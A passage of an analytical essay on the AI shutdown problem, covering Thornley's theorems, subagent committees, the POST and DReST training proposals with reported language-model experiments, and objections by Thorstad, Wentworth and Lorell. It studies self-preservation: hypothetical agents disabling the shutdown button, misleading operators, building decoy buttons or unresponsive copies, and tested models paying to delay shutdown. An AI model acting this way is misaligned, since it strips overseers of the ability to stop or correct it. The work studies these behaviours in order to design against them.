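More patient agents will give up more to avoid shutdown. In Thornley's example, an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it is willing to give up all 50 to avoid being shut down between the two steps. Making agents impatient would reduce the problem, but very impatient agents would not be much use. An agent that considered only the next step, for example, would seem to us to be acting aimlessly.

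These theorems go further than the 2015 result. They cover agents that are not utility maximizers, and the First Theorem covers even some agents with preferential gaps. The First Theorem also gives conditions under which an agent acts on an incentive to interfere, whereas Soares and colleagues show only that the agent has such an incentive. The Second and Third Theorems show what designers would have to give up, since an agent that makes fewer distinctions or is less patient has less reason to interfere but is also less useful.

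### Menu, history and framing

Whether contextual values break these conditions depends on what activates the values, which could be the available options, the events before the choice, or the way someone presents it.

If the available options activate one of an agent's values, the agent violates Option Set Independence. The office agent with a minimum finishing score did this by carrying on when it could stop at once but asking for ten minutes when it couldn't. Such an agent's preference between running and shutdown in a two-option test may not hold when its options are Leave, Prevent and Cause. It might leave the button alone after resisting shutdown in the test, or disable the button after accepting shutdown.

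If past events activate a value, an agent can still meet all the conditions. A trajectory includes everything that has happened so far, as Thornley points out when he explains that Backward Induction doesn't require an agent to ignore its past. An agent that stops when a chat message has arrived, and otherwise works, can have stable preferences. It ranks "message, then stop" above "message, then work", and "no message, then work" above "no message, then stop". These four trajectories are all different, so the two preferences don't conflict. The agent has a single preference relation over trajectories that include the past, even though it seems to switch between two values.

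Framing effects are harder to accommodate. An operator can write "I'm going to shut you down" or "I'm ending this session" and run the same script either way. An agent might understand that the consequences are identical, yet prefer carrying on after one wording and shutdown after the other. Each of Thornley's conditions is about an agent's preference relation, and this agent has no single preference relation that covers both cases.

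A defender of the theorems could reply that the wording is part of the trajectory, since the agent read it before choosing. This restores a stable preference relation but makes it less useful for prediction. If every change of wording creates new trajectories, we can't infer what the agent prefers under one wording from what it prefers under another. In the extreme case, we again have a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does. The reply fails altogether if the agent's ranking differs between two runs with exactly the same history, because nothing in the trajectories could then account for the difference.

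An agent with contextual values can violate other conditions too. Suppose an office agent compares two options by obedience if their obedience scores differ by at least five, and by finishing otherwise. With the scores from the earlier table, it ranks carrying on above asking for an hour, asking for an hour above asking for ten minutes, and asking for ten minutes above carrying on. This violates Transitivity, even though each comparison stays the same whatever other options are available. Another agent might care about staying on only when the chance of shutdown exceeds 5%. It violates Better Chances, because it won't try to reduce the chance from 4% to 2%.

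Thornley concedes that useful agents might violate Transitivity, but he finds it hard to see how this would keep them from interfering with the button. That seems right for the agent with the circular ranking, because how it ranks three ways of handling a report doesn't affect whether it prefers running to shutdown. The agent that ignores small risks is safer only when the risk of shutdown is small, and would still reduce a 50% chance of shutdown to 10%.

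The Third Theorem is probably the most vulnerable to contextual values, because it assumes that one set of preferences governs how the agent trades off doing well in the morning against doing well in the afternoon. If the active value is finishing in the morning and obedience in the afternoon, it is unclear what the number assigned to the afternoon should measure. A value that becomes active only at the button can't have led the agent to make sacrifices hours earlier. The agent would make those sacrifices only if a value active in the morning favoured an afternoon without a shutdown, which a finishing value may well do.

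### The First Theorem at the button

The First Theorem is about preferences in a single state, so it might apply even to an agent whose values vary. Whatever the agent values at other times, some value is active when it reaches the button. If that value makes the agent prefer running to shutdown and satisfies the six conditions, the agent will choose Prevent.

This argument is valid. Every step of the proof can use the ranking that applies at the button, and none depends on how the agent would rank the same lotteries at another time. An agent could obey its operator in every other situation and still disable the button in this one. So designers can't count on contextual values alone for protection. How often the wrong value is active also matters, but that depends on training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

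However, the argument assumes that the active value ranks lotteries, including ones the agent is not currently choosing between, and responds sensibly to changes in their probabilities. A value that amounts to a habit might not do this. If the finishing value only makes the office agent keep typing, the agent will type until the power goes off and never consider the button.

The same value must also guide the agent throughout its consideration of the options. Thinking about disabling the button could activate obedience, especially if training has punished similar plans. The agent would then judge Prevent by one value and Leave by another, and neither value's ranking would determine the choice.

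In a shutdown-influencing state, the agent's action also cannot affect which value is active afterwards. If choosing Prevent sets off an alarm that makes the agent more obedient from then on, running after Prevent differs from running after Leave, so by definition the agent is not in a shutdown-influencing state.

One value might also control the choice only some of the time. If the agent picks a value at random, with an 88% chance of picking finishing and a 12% chance of picking obedience, it might choose Prevent in 88% of cases. Thornley's theorem is about what an agent does reliably, so it doesn't cover this agent as a whole. But the operator would still have reason to worry, because the agent would usually try to block the button.

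### Expecting a different value later

Backward Induction requires the agent to predict what it would choose at the next step, but not to approve of that choice. An agent can therefore satisfy the condition even if it expects to act on a different value later, as long as it judges those later choices by its present value.

This can change its behaviour at the button. Suppose nobody presses the button. If finishing is active next, the office agent will complete the report, which scores 10 for finishing and 2 for obedience. If obedience is active next, it will drop the report and wait for instructions, which scores 0 for finishing and 6 for obedience. Shutdown would score 0 for finishing and 5 for obedience.

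| Active now | Expected to be active next | Score if it keeps running | Score if it shuts down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing | Finishing | 10 | 0 | Prevent |
| Finishing | Obedience | 0 | 0 | No preference |
| Obedience | Finishing | 2 | 5 | Cause |
| Obedience | Obedience | 6 | 5 | Prevent |

If the agent wants to finish the report now but expects to want to obey next, it has no reason to protect itself, because it won't finish the report anyway. If it wants to obey now but expects to want to finish the report next, it would rather shut down than disobey later, so it tries to get the button pressed. In the last case, perhaps the most surprising, an agent that cares only about obedience resists shutdown because it has to be running to follow instructions. This happens because these scores are independent of how the agent treated the button, as Indifference to Attempted Button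 Manipulation requires.

The agent's predictions don't have to be correct. Lotteries represent the agent's own beliefs, so an agent that wrongly expects its motivation to finish the report to remain active still satisfies Backward Induction and chooses Prevent, even if it abandons the report five minutes later.

The agent can't affect which value comes next in a shutdown-influencing state, but it might be able to in other states. Soares and colleagues note that a utility maximizer normally has a reason to resist changes to its utility function, because a future version with different goals would serve its current goals less well. When finishing is its active value, the office agent has the same kind of reason to close the chat window if it knows that chat messages activate its obedience.

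One could try to design an agent that doesn't mind such a change. Arbital's online reference entry *Utility indifference* describes the goal as a switch that moves an AI from one utility function to another. The AI would want to preserve the switch, but not to cause or prevent its use. Soares and colleagues examine a variation on a technique from Stuart Armstrong, which adds a correction to the utility of shutting down. The correction equals the utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button minus the utility it expects if somebody does. Both cases then have the same expected utility, so the agent won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely.

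Thornley observes that agents with a correction of this kind violate Option Set Independence. If the best thing the agent can do while running is write a report worth 1, the correction makes shutting down worth 1 too, so the agent is indifferent between the two. If the agent could also write a report worth 2, the correction would make shutting down worth 2, and the agent would prefer shutting down to writing the first report. The theorems don't apply to such an agent because its preference between two options depends on which other options are available.

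The escape has a drawback, because the agent behaves as though it were certain that nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5, but the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent expects 10 in the unpressed case, and the correction gives it 10 in the pressed case as well. It therefore builds the arm. If the agent writes software to run heavy machinery, it also won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button.

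### When someone has asked the agent to stop

In June 2026, Thorstad argued that the First Theorem leaves out whether anyone has asked the agent to shut down. It describes only unconditional preferences, like his dog's preference for eating what it finds on a walk. He therefore adds an earlier stage to the shutdown-influencing state, in which a human may request a shutdown before the agent chooses what to do about the button.

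Such a request makes a press more likely, and it also gives the agent new evidence that carrying on might do serious harm. Suppose the office agent values finishing at 10, shutdown at 0 and bankrupting the company with a false figure at −1,000. If the agent puts the chance of bankruptcy at 0.1%, carrying on has an expected value of about 9, and it will resist shutdown. If an urgent request from the finance director raises its estimate to 5%, the expected value falls to about −40. The agent can satisfy all six conditions throughout, but according to the First Theorem, it will now choose Cause. Thorstad connects this idea with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine treats human behaviour as evidence about what humans want.

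This works only if the agent sees the request as evidence about something it cares about. Soares and colleagues already raised this difficulty in 2015, using the example of an agent whose programmers tell it to maximize people's inner satisfaction. The agent is uncertain how to do this, so it has reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will still resist people who try to turn it off to stop it from drugging everyone. Similarly, if the office agent cares only about the number of finished reports, the finance director's message gives it no reason to think that finishing is bad.

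Thorstad also argues that a shutdown request changes the trajectories themselves. An agent that respects human preferences might not care whether it prevents the button from being pressed when nobody has asked it to shut down. After a request, it will prefer complying to disobeying, even if everything that follows is the same. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it. Its values are contextual only in that they depend on history, and it can have a single stable preference relation over trajectories that include the request.

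*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds such a request into a formal model. The human's command to shut down is a context variable, which the robot receives along with the human's preferences over acts. The robot must never try to cause its own shutdown while the human wants it to run. Preferences about shutdown must also be independent of preferences about everything else, so a command to shut down should not change which of two reports counts as better.

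A shutdown request can help the operator only once the agent has received it. The agent with a switch shuts down willingly after a press, but it may mislead its operator beforehand to avoid one. Under Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem, the agent must not prevent requests, and he could reply that an agent that respects human preferences would not want to silence its operator. That reply works only if the agent also respects requests that nobody has made yet.

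### Training an agent to leave the button alone

Engineers could try to instil this respect directly by putting an agent in situations where it can block someone's access to the button and giving it less reward whenever it does. Thornley doubts that the agent would learn a general enough dislike of manipulation. It might still hide behaviour that would make people press the button, talk them out of pressing it, threaten them, build a decoy button, or create copies of itself that don't respond to the button. Engineers could train against each of these methods, but they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned to dislike manipulation in general or only those specific methods. The Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent would make some sacrifice to find a method that its training had missed.

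Shard theory gives a further reason to take this worry seriously. If reinforcement builds values that are most active in situations like those in training, a trained dislike of touching the button will also be a contextual value, and may be inactive when the agent thinks of something new. Soares and colleagues similarly object that penalizing manipulation in the utility function gives the agent a reason to search for ways of influencing people that don't meet the definition of manipulation. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns bread.

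The dislike might also be too weak. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, we can say how strong it must be. Let D be how much better running is than shutdown, and d how much the agent dislikes choosing Prevent. The agent prefers Prevent to Leave if

(g − f) × D > d

With the office agent's probabilities and D = 10, the left side is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a dislike of 5 is enough. If the agent later finds an opportunity that makes running worth 100 more than shutdown, the left side is 40 and a dislike of 5 is no longer enough. Thornley worries about this kind of case, in which an aversion that was strong enough throughout training is outweighed by an unusually attractive opportunity in deployment.

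Thorstad replies that we need to train this specific dislike only if the agent is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who ask it to stop. The difficulty of making an agent always do what we want doesn't show that it has such a disposition. His dog doesn't always do what he wants, he writes, "but he will not eat me". A broad concern for people could cover methods that nobody trained the agent to avoid. It could also help with the problem of strength, because the agent's reluctance to disobey would grow with the potential harm to people.

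But Thornley wants assurance, and operators cannot be sure of a disposition that an agent only probably has. Thorstad has the better argument on whether the First Theorem gives us reason to expect catastrophe, since the theorem assumes that the agent lacks the concern for people that would prevent one. Researchers could partly test whether trained networks have a concern that broad by training an agent not to use half of the methods on Thornley's list and seeing whether it also avoids the other half.

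## Does a committee of subagents with vetoes escape the shutdown theorems?

Unlike contextual values, which are active at different times, every member of a committee can block any change. These vetoes create preferential gaps, which violate Completeness. The Second and Third Theorems both assume Completeness, so a committee seems well placed to escape them. Whether it does depends on how strongly its members disagree about shutdown.

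### Incomplete preferences as a committee

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* gives the example of an agent that prefers any pizza topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. The agent won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. This is a preferential gap, so no utility function over toppings describes the agent.

An agent could be a committee of two members, one who wants pepperoni on a pizza and one who wants mushroom, that accepts a trade only if neither member loses by it. If each option is scored by its value to the first and second member, plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1) and both together are (1, 1). The agent prefers one option to another when at least one number is higher and neither is lower. Pepperoni and mushroom are each higher on one number and lower on the other, so the agent prefers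 neither, and there is a preferential gap between them.

Wentworth argues that a committee like this can represent any preferences that don't run in a circle. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences. It is 1 for an agent that ranks all its options in a single list and 2 for the pizza agent. It is finite if there are finitely many options, but infinitely many options may require infinitely many members.

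The same method covers some preferences that depend on the past. Suppose someone prefers New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, and Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as two states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other and so has no preference between them, which is another gap in their preferences. A committee can therefore represent contextual values that past events activate, as long as the resulting preferences aren't circular.

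The unanimity rule matters more than the members do. A commenter on the essay imagined that the mushroom member could sabotage the agent whenever it had pepperoni alone, until the agent gave up the pepperoni. The agent would then treat pepperoni alone as worse than plain cheese, and a single ranking would describe its preferences, even though its two members still wanted the same things as before. Wentworth agreed that the result depends mostly on how the subagents interact.

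Another commenter asked what an agent with plain cheese would do if it had to choose between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth says the preferences leave this open and the answer depends on the agent's internal structure. The commenter also asked how close the agent must get to a mushroom pizza before it counts as having one. We also need to know which option counts as keeping what the agent has to predict what a committee will do at a shutdown button. Thornley avoids this question by defining a lack of preference differently. On his definition, an agent that lacks a preference between two options sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other.

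### Thirty-six comparisons

The number of gaps a committee has between running and shutdown depends on its members. Thornley illustrates the Second Theorem with an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown. When the shutdown time is the same, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a trajectory that ends in early shutdown with one that ends in late shutdown.

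If the agent's preferences are complete, the Second Theorem implies that, for each short trajectory, the agent can be indifferent between it and at most one long trajectory. The agent can therefore lack a preference in at most six pairs, which leaves at least thirty in which it has a reason to want shutdown to happen earlier or later.

For comparison, suppose one committee member wants facts and the other wants early shutdown. The shutdown member vetoes every move from a short trajectory to a long one. The facts member vetoes a move from long to short only if it would lose facts, which happens in 15 of the 36 pairs. In the other 21, both members accept the move to the short trajectory, so the committee is far from neutral about shutdown, even though it has more gaps than an agent with complete preferences.

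Suppose both members want facts, but one adds a bonus to every long trajectory and the other subtracts the same amount. The size of the bonus makes a large difference.

| Committee | Gaps | Prefers short | Prefers long |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wants facts, one wants early shutdown | 15 | 21 | 0 |
| One wants facts, one wants late shutdown | 15 | 0 | 21 |
| Both want facts, bonus of 1 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
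| Both want facts, bonus of 3 | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Both want facts, bonus of 100 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

With a bonus of 1, the committee has no more gaps than complete preferences allow, but any bonus above 5, such as 100, makes every pair a gap here. The agent still prefers more facts to fewer at each shutdown time, because both members agree about that. But if the agent could discover 150 facts before a late shutdown and none before an early one, even the member that subtracts 100 would favour the long trajectory. For the committee to stay neutral, the shutdown time must matter more to each member than any possible difference in facts.

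Two members are enough, however many shutdown times there are. One prefers later shutdown, the other prefers earlier shutdown, and both use other facts only to break ties. They agree about trajectories of the same length and disagree about all others. Few committees would have this structure by chance.

A committee with this pattern escapes the Second and Third Theorems. The Third Theorem's proof starts from the claim that the agent ranks carrying on at least as high as shutting down, or the reverse. This committee ranks neither option at least as high as the other, so we can't infer that it would sacrifice any work to affect the button.

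### A committee that agrees about shutdown

The First Theorem doesn't assume Completeness. It can still apply to an agent with preferential gaps between almost all pairs of options, as long as the agent has a preference between running and shutdown when it reaches the button.

Suppose the office agent has one member that cares about the report and another that cares about answering email. They disagree about how to spend the afternoon, so the agent has many gaps between ways of working. But neither gets anything done after a shutdown. Let running be worth 10 to the report member and 4 to the email member, and shutdown 0 to both. With the earlier probabilities of a press, the expected utilities are:

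| Action | Chance of a press | Report member | Email member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10% | 9 | 3.6 |
| Leave | 50% | 5 | 2 |
| Cause | 90% | 1 | 0.4 |

Both members vote for Prevent. Because each maximizes expected utility and they share beliefs, the preferences they agree on satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Better Chances and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. If the committee also thinks one step ahead and doesn't mind touching the button, all six conditions of the First Theorem hold.

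One dissenting member can change the outcome. If a third member values shutdown at 5 and running at 0, its expected utility is 2.5 for Leave and 0.5 for Prevent, so it vetoes Prevent. The other two would veto Cause, so the committee leaves the button alone.

However, vetoes preserve whatever is already happening, so this works only if leaving the button alone is the default. Suppose the agent has installed a script that blocks the button and keeps running unless the committee agrees to remove it. The report member and the email member will veto its removal, so the button will stay disabled.

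### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents to have the pattern of gaps in the last row of the table of thirty-six comparisons, a condition he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories with the same shutdown time and none between trajectories with different shutdown times. The First Theorem then doesn't imply anything about how the agent will treat the button, because the agent has no preference between running and being shut down.

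This isn't enough to make the agent safe, because an agent that chooses at random whenever it lacks a preference might disable the button half the time. Thornley (2025) therefore considers agents that are uncertain about when they will shut down, and proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies Neutrality. Roughly, a neutral agent never sacrifices anything it values to shift probability from one shutdown time to another.

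For example, suppose an agent summarizing a legal case has a 65% chance of shutting down early and a 35% chance of shutting down late. Its summary will score 3 if it shuts down early and 9 if it shuts down late. The agent could spend time on a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75%, but the summary would then score only 1 after an early shutdown and 7 after a late one.

- Without the script, the expected score is 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1.
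- With the script, it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5.

An agent that maximizes its expected score writes the script, but a neutral agent doesn't, because the script makes the summary worse whenever the shutdown comes. The neutral agent acts as though it were certain that it couldn't affect the chance of shutdown. With the chances held at 65% and 35%, the script would reduce the expected score from 5.1 to 3.1.

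The committee with a bonus of 100 does not satisfy Neutrality, even though it has exactly the gaps that POST requires. Writing the script raises expected utility from 40.1 to 80.5 for the member that favours late shutdown and lowers it from −29.9 to −69.5 for the other member, so the committee has a gap between writing the script and not writing it. If not writing it is the default, a veto keeps the agent from interfering, but an agent that settles gaps at random will sometimes write the script. An agent without a safe default therefore needs Thornley's further conditions as well as the gaps that POST requires.

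Neutrality also doesn't settle whether the agent interferes with shutdown when doing so uses no resources. Thornley suggests that the designers make sure interfering always uses at least a little of some resource, such as time or computing power. The agent then has a definite preference against interfering. In the discussion of *What's Hard About the Shutdown Problem*, a defender of the proposal adds that filling in the remaining gaps in the agent's preferences wouldn't undo this one. *Why Not Subagents?* examines whether gaps last when subagents can bargain.

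### Training agents to satisfy POST

To train an agent to satisfy POST, engineers have to reward it for varying its shutdown time without rewarding it for doing worse work. Thornley does this with a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent faces the same task many times in a row. Each time, its score is divided by the best possible score for the shutdown time it chose, so a long trajectory has no advantage merely because it leaves more time to work. DReST then discounts the reward once for each earlier trajectory of the same length. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent chose long trajectories in its first two attempts, an equally good long trajectory on the third earns 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% as much as a short one.

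An agent that could remember its earlier choices would alternate between lengths. Under DReST, the agent lacks this information, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then working as well as possible for that length.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, found that this works for simple agents that move around a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks, including language models. They later found that some of their language model results partly reflected the order of the options in the prompts, and reran those experiments with larger models. The figures below come from the October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

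In the grid experiments, agents collect coins and can delay shutdown by stepping on a button. The researchers measured how evenly each agent divided its choices between the two shutdown times, from 0 (always the same one) to 1 (an even split). In grids they had not seen in training, agents with an ordinary reward scored 0, while agents trained with DReST scored about 0.75. The DReST agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the shutdown time they chose (74%, compared with 64% to 67%). This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that choosing randomly kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids.

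The language models were Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each training prompt described a task and let the model choose when it would shut down and, usually, how good its work would be. After DReST training, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for evenness on unfamiliar tasks, compared with at most 0.06 after training with an ordinary reward. The DReST-trained models still chose the better work almost every time.

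The harder test used the kind of choice in the legal summary example, which didn't appear in training. The table shows how often each model paid to delay its shutdown. In the low-gain version, paying raised the expected score by at most 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary reward | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
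| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST moved every model towards Neutrality, and Cullen and colleagues give good reasons to think that it did more than make the models erratic. Random noise would push the rates towards 50%, but two models fell below 50% on the low-gain test. The models also still chose sensibly in other situations. They influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the work itself, and in at most 8% when it lowered both the expected score and the quality of the work.

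But a neutral agent would never accept a loss to delay shutdown, and on the main test all four models did so in about two thirds or more of their answers. They had learned to choose evenly between shutdown times when they knew what each choice would lead to, but when the outcome was uncertain, they mostly still behaved like agents that maximize their expected score. They were also answering written questions about hypothetical shutdowns and had no real way to prevent one.

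### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents perform worse. In his example, an agent on a grid has two steps before it shuts down, but can press a button to get three more and collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button. An agent that satisfies POST presses it only some of the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. He compares this agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The tax dodger ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail, just as the agent ignores that the button affects how long it has.

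A defender of POST can reply that this random choice occurs only when the agent knows exactly when each option will end. In deployment, most actions leave some chance of shutdown at every possible time, and a neutral agent then reliably does the best work it can for each of those times. Thornley argues that such agents can be useful, though Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this experimentally.

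Even so, a neutral agent would decline to write the script in the legal summary example, which would lower its expected score. Thorstad is right that this is a real drawback when a longer run would help people. But the proposal intends it, because an agent that would make sacrifices to stay on for good reasons would also make them for bad ones. Whether the drawback is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown otherwise, which Thorstad disputes.

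POST also does not by itself rule out an agent creating other agents that are not neutral, as Cullen and colleagues concede in discussing their results. However, exact copies of the agent would be neutral too, and the agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide what it was doing merely to postpone a shutdown.

### Subagents that imagine the button in different positions

Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed a two-member committee designed for the shutdown problem. The working member evaluates every plan as though something outside the agent's control had fixed the shutdown button in the unpressed position, while the shutdown member assumes it was fixed in the pressed position. The agent departs from its default action only if both members accept the change.

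Suppose the office agent considers working until somebody presses the button and then shutting down. The working member assumes that nobody will press it, so it expects a finished report, worth 10. The shutdown member assumes that somebody will, so it expects a prompt shutdown, also worth 10. Neither expects to sacrifice anything. If the agent instead spends effort misleading its operator about its progress, the working member's score falls to 9, and it sees no benefit in return because it doesn't believe that the operator's opinion can affect the button. If the agent cuts the wire from the button, the working member again gains nothing, and the shutdown member vetoes the plan.

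The working member believes there is a 0% chance that the shutdown button will be pressed, whatever the agent does, and the shutdown member believes the chance is 100%. Neither therefore thinks it is in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state, so the First Theorem doesn't imply that either would interfere with the button.

The agent with a corrected utility function that Soares and colleagues examined has a reason to build an arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails, but the working member does not. The working member imagines someone holding the button in place, which reveals nothing about the coin, so it expects the toss to be worth 5 with or without the arm.

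Wentworth and Lorell consider the choice of default the proposal's most important shortcoming. Designers would want a default that does little harm, and doing nothing is the obvious candidate. But if doing nothing is already the best possible outcome for the shutdown member, it will veto everything else and the agent will never act. The shutdown member's utility function therefore has to rate some outcome above inactivity. One commenter suggested adding an action in which the agent does nothing and the shutdown member gets an extra point.

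The designers must also decide how to divide the gains from cooperation among the members. Wentworth and Lorell would give most of the bargaining power to the working member, so that the agent mainly does its job. A commenter doubted that this division would last, since any member with a veto can threaten to block everything until it receives an equal share.

Other objections concern the members' beliefs. An agent that acts as though the button had nothing to do with anyone pressing it would make foolish bets. One suggested fix is to add a third member with accurate beliefs that cares only about winning bets inside the agent, but it is unclear whether this member would bring back the incentive to manipulate the button. The shutdown member may also block investments. If the office agent could spend the morning learning a faster way to write reports, a member that is certain of a shutdown at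 noon might consider the morning wasted. Wentworth replies that this depends on the shutdown member's utility function, which need not value reports at all.

Another commenter observed that the members might even try to get rid of each other before anyone presses the button, because each would do better without the other's veto. If one succeeded, the removed member's veto would no longer protect the operator.

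*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a design that doesn't need a default. The design still has two components, but they don't bargain. Obeying a shutdown instruction has absolute priority over the task, so the task affects the choice only among equally obedient options. Getting an agent to learn this priority is difficult. If its examples show only that people value obedience very highly, it may give obedience a large but finite weight, which a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh.

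### Would ordinary training produce such a committee?

POST and the proposal with two imagined button positions are both deliberate designs. For a system that nobody designed this way, we have to ask whether training would produce a committee by itself, and whether its members would disagree about shutdown.

Wentworth gives some reason to expect committees. Pressures such as evolution and market competition select against systems that waste resources, but usually not against systems whose preferences depend on their past. He suspects that human behaviour is closer to negotiation among several subagents than to the choices of a single optimizer, but he considers it an open empirical question whether trained neural networks contain subagents. His argument also covers only choices without uncertainty, and an agent at a shutdown button is usually uncertain about what will happen.

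If training did produce a committee, its members would probably have more in common than those of the committee with a bonus of 100. Suppose reinforcement created one subagent for writing reports, another for answering email and a third for fixing code. Each would have developed because it helped the agent complete tasks, which the agent can't do after it shuts down. So all three could choose Prevent even if they disagreed about everything else.

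Training on stop messages might add a member that objects. This would help if the member also cared about stop messages the agent hadn't yet received and were active when the agent considered the button. But one objector gives the committee a gap only where the members disagree. For the agent to be neutral in all thirty-six comparisons, the members' opposed concerns about shutdown time would have to outweigh everything else they wanted, and an ordinary reward doesn't favour this arrangement.

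The results for models that Cullen and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward are consistent with this. These models nearly always chose the same shutdown time when the prompt offered a choice, and they gave something up to delay shutdown in 86% to 98% of answers on the main test. They behaved much the same before this training, at rates of 81% to 99%. These results show that the neutral pattern was absent until the researchers trained for it. They don't show that the models wanted to survive, since the prompts gave them a score and a later shutdown usually raised it.

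An accidental committee might still be slow to resist shutdown because its members couldn't agree on a plan. It might be equally slow to comply, because a member that wants to finish the work can veto stopping without interfering with the shutdown button.

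## Will competing subagents merge into a single utility maximizer?

A committee keeps its preferential gaps only as long as its members keep their vetoes. Wentworth originally argued that a committee could keep these gaps without wasting anything. He changed his mind after Nate Soares pointed out that his model let the members trade goods but not sign contracts. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with Lorell, argues that contracts would turn the members into a single utility maximizer. Such a merger would be a problem for Thornley's proposal, which relies on preferential gaps between trajectories with different shutdown times.

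### A contract between two vetoes

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, John and David have to share a pizza. Their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David start with a plain cheese pizza. Occasionally, someone offers to swap their pizza for another, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would end up better off.

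Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his veto on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then have a complete ranking, which from best to worst is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

How much each person gains depends on the offers. Suppose they get three offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely sequences. The table shows how many sequences end with each pizza, and the average utility for each person.

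| Contract | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 | 9 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 1 | 19 | 7 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 2/3 | 1 | 17 | 9 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

If John and David both give up their vetoes for certain, they get anchovy less often, and John gets most of the benefit. If pepperoni were offered more often, the contract would leave David worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. When John and David sign, a random draw decides whether David gives up his veto, with the probability chosen so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which both of them want.

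The same method works whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. This pattern is a preferential gap, and Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. C becomes more frequent if the agent is allowed to move from A to C more often, and less frequent if it is allowed to move from C to B more often. Some combination of the two changes keeps C's frequency the same and replaces some As with Bs.

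An agent without any such gaps is already a utility maximizer in their sense. If we group options that the agent has no preference between, every option in a group must compare the same way with any option outside it, since otherwise there would be a gap. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and an option's utility can be its group's position in that ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps are unstable, because an agent with a gap can do better by its own preferences by signing a contract that closes it.

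We can apply this to a committee in which one member wants early shutdown, the other wants late shutdown, and both prefer more pages when the shutdown time is the same. Suppose the agent would shut down at noon with five pages written. Under a contract, the first member sometimes lets the agent switch to shutting down at six o'clock with six pages, and the second sometimes lets it switch from that to shutting down at noon with eight pages. Late shutdowns can stay as frequent as before while the agent writes more. But the agent now acts to change its shutdown time, which the members' vetoes used to prevent.

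### What the contract assumes

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. One is that John and David are too short-sighted to accept a worse pizza in the hope of exchanging it for a better one, yet far-sighted enough to sign a contract purely for the sake of later trades. In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley considers the suggestion that short-sighted agents would have to protect themselves by precommitting. But an agent too short-sighted to foresee a sequence of trades also can't see why it should precommit.

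However, something other than the agent could supply the foresight. A designer might adjust the agent's preferences in advance, or training might favour versions of a network that waste less. Alternatively, the members could be far-sighted throughout. They would then value a mushroom pizza partly for what they could trade it for, and this trade value would fall as time ran out or as they learned that nobody nearby wanted mushrooms. The contract would have to specify how to respond to such changes, so it would be more a policy than a fixed ranking.

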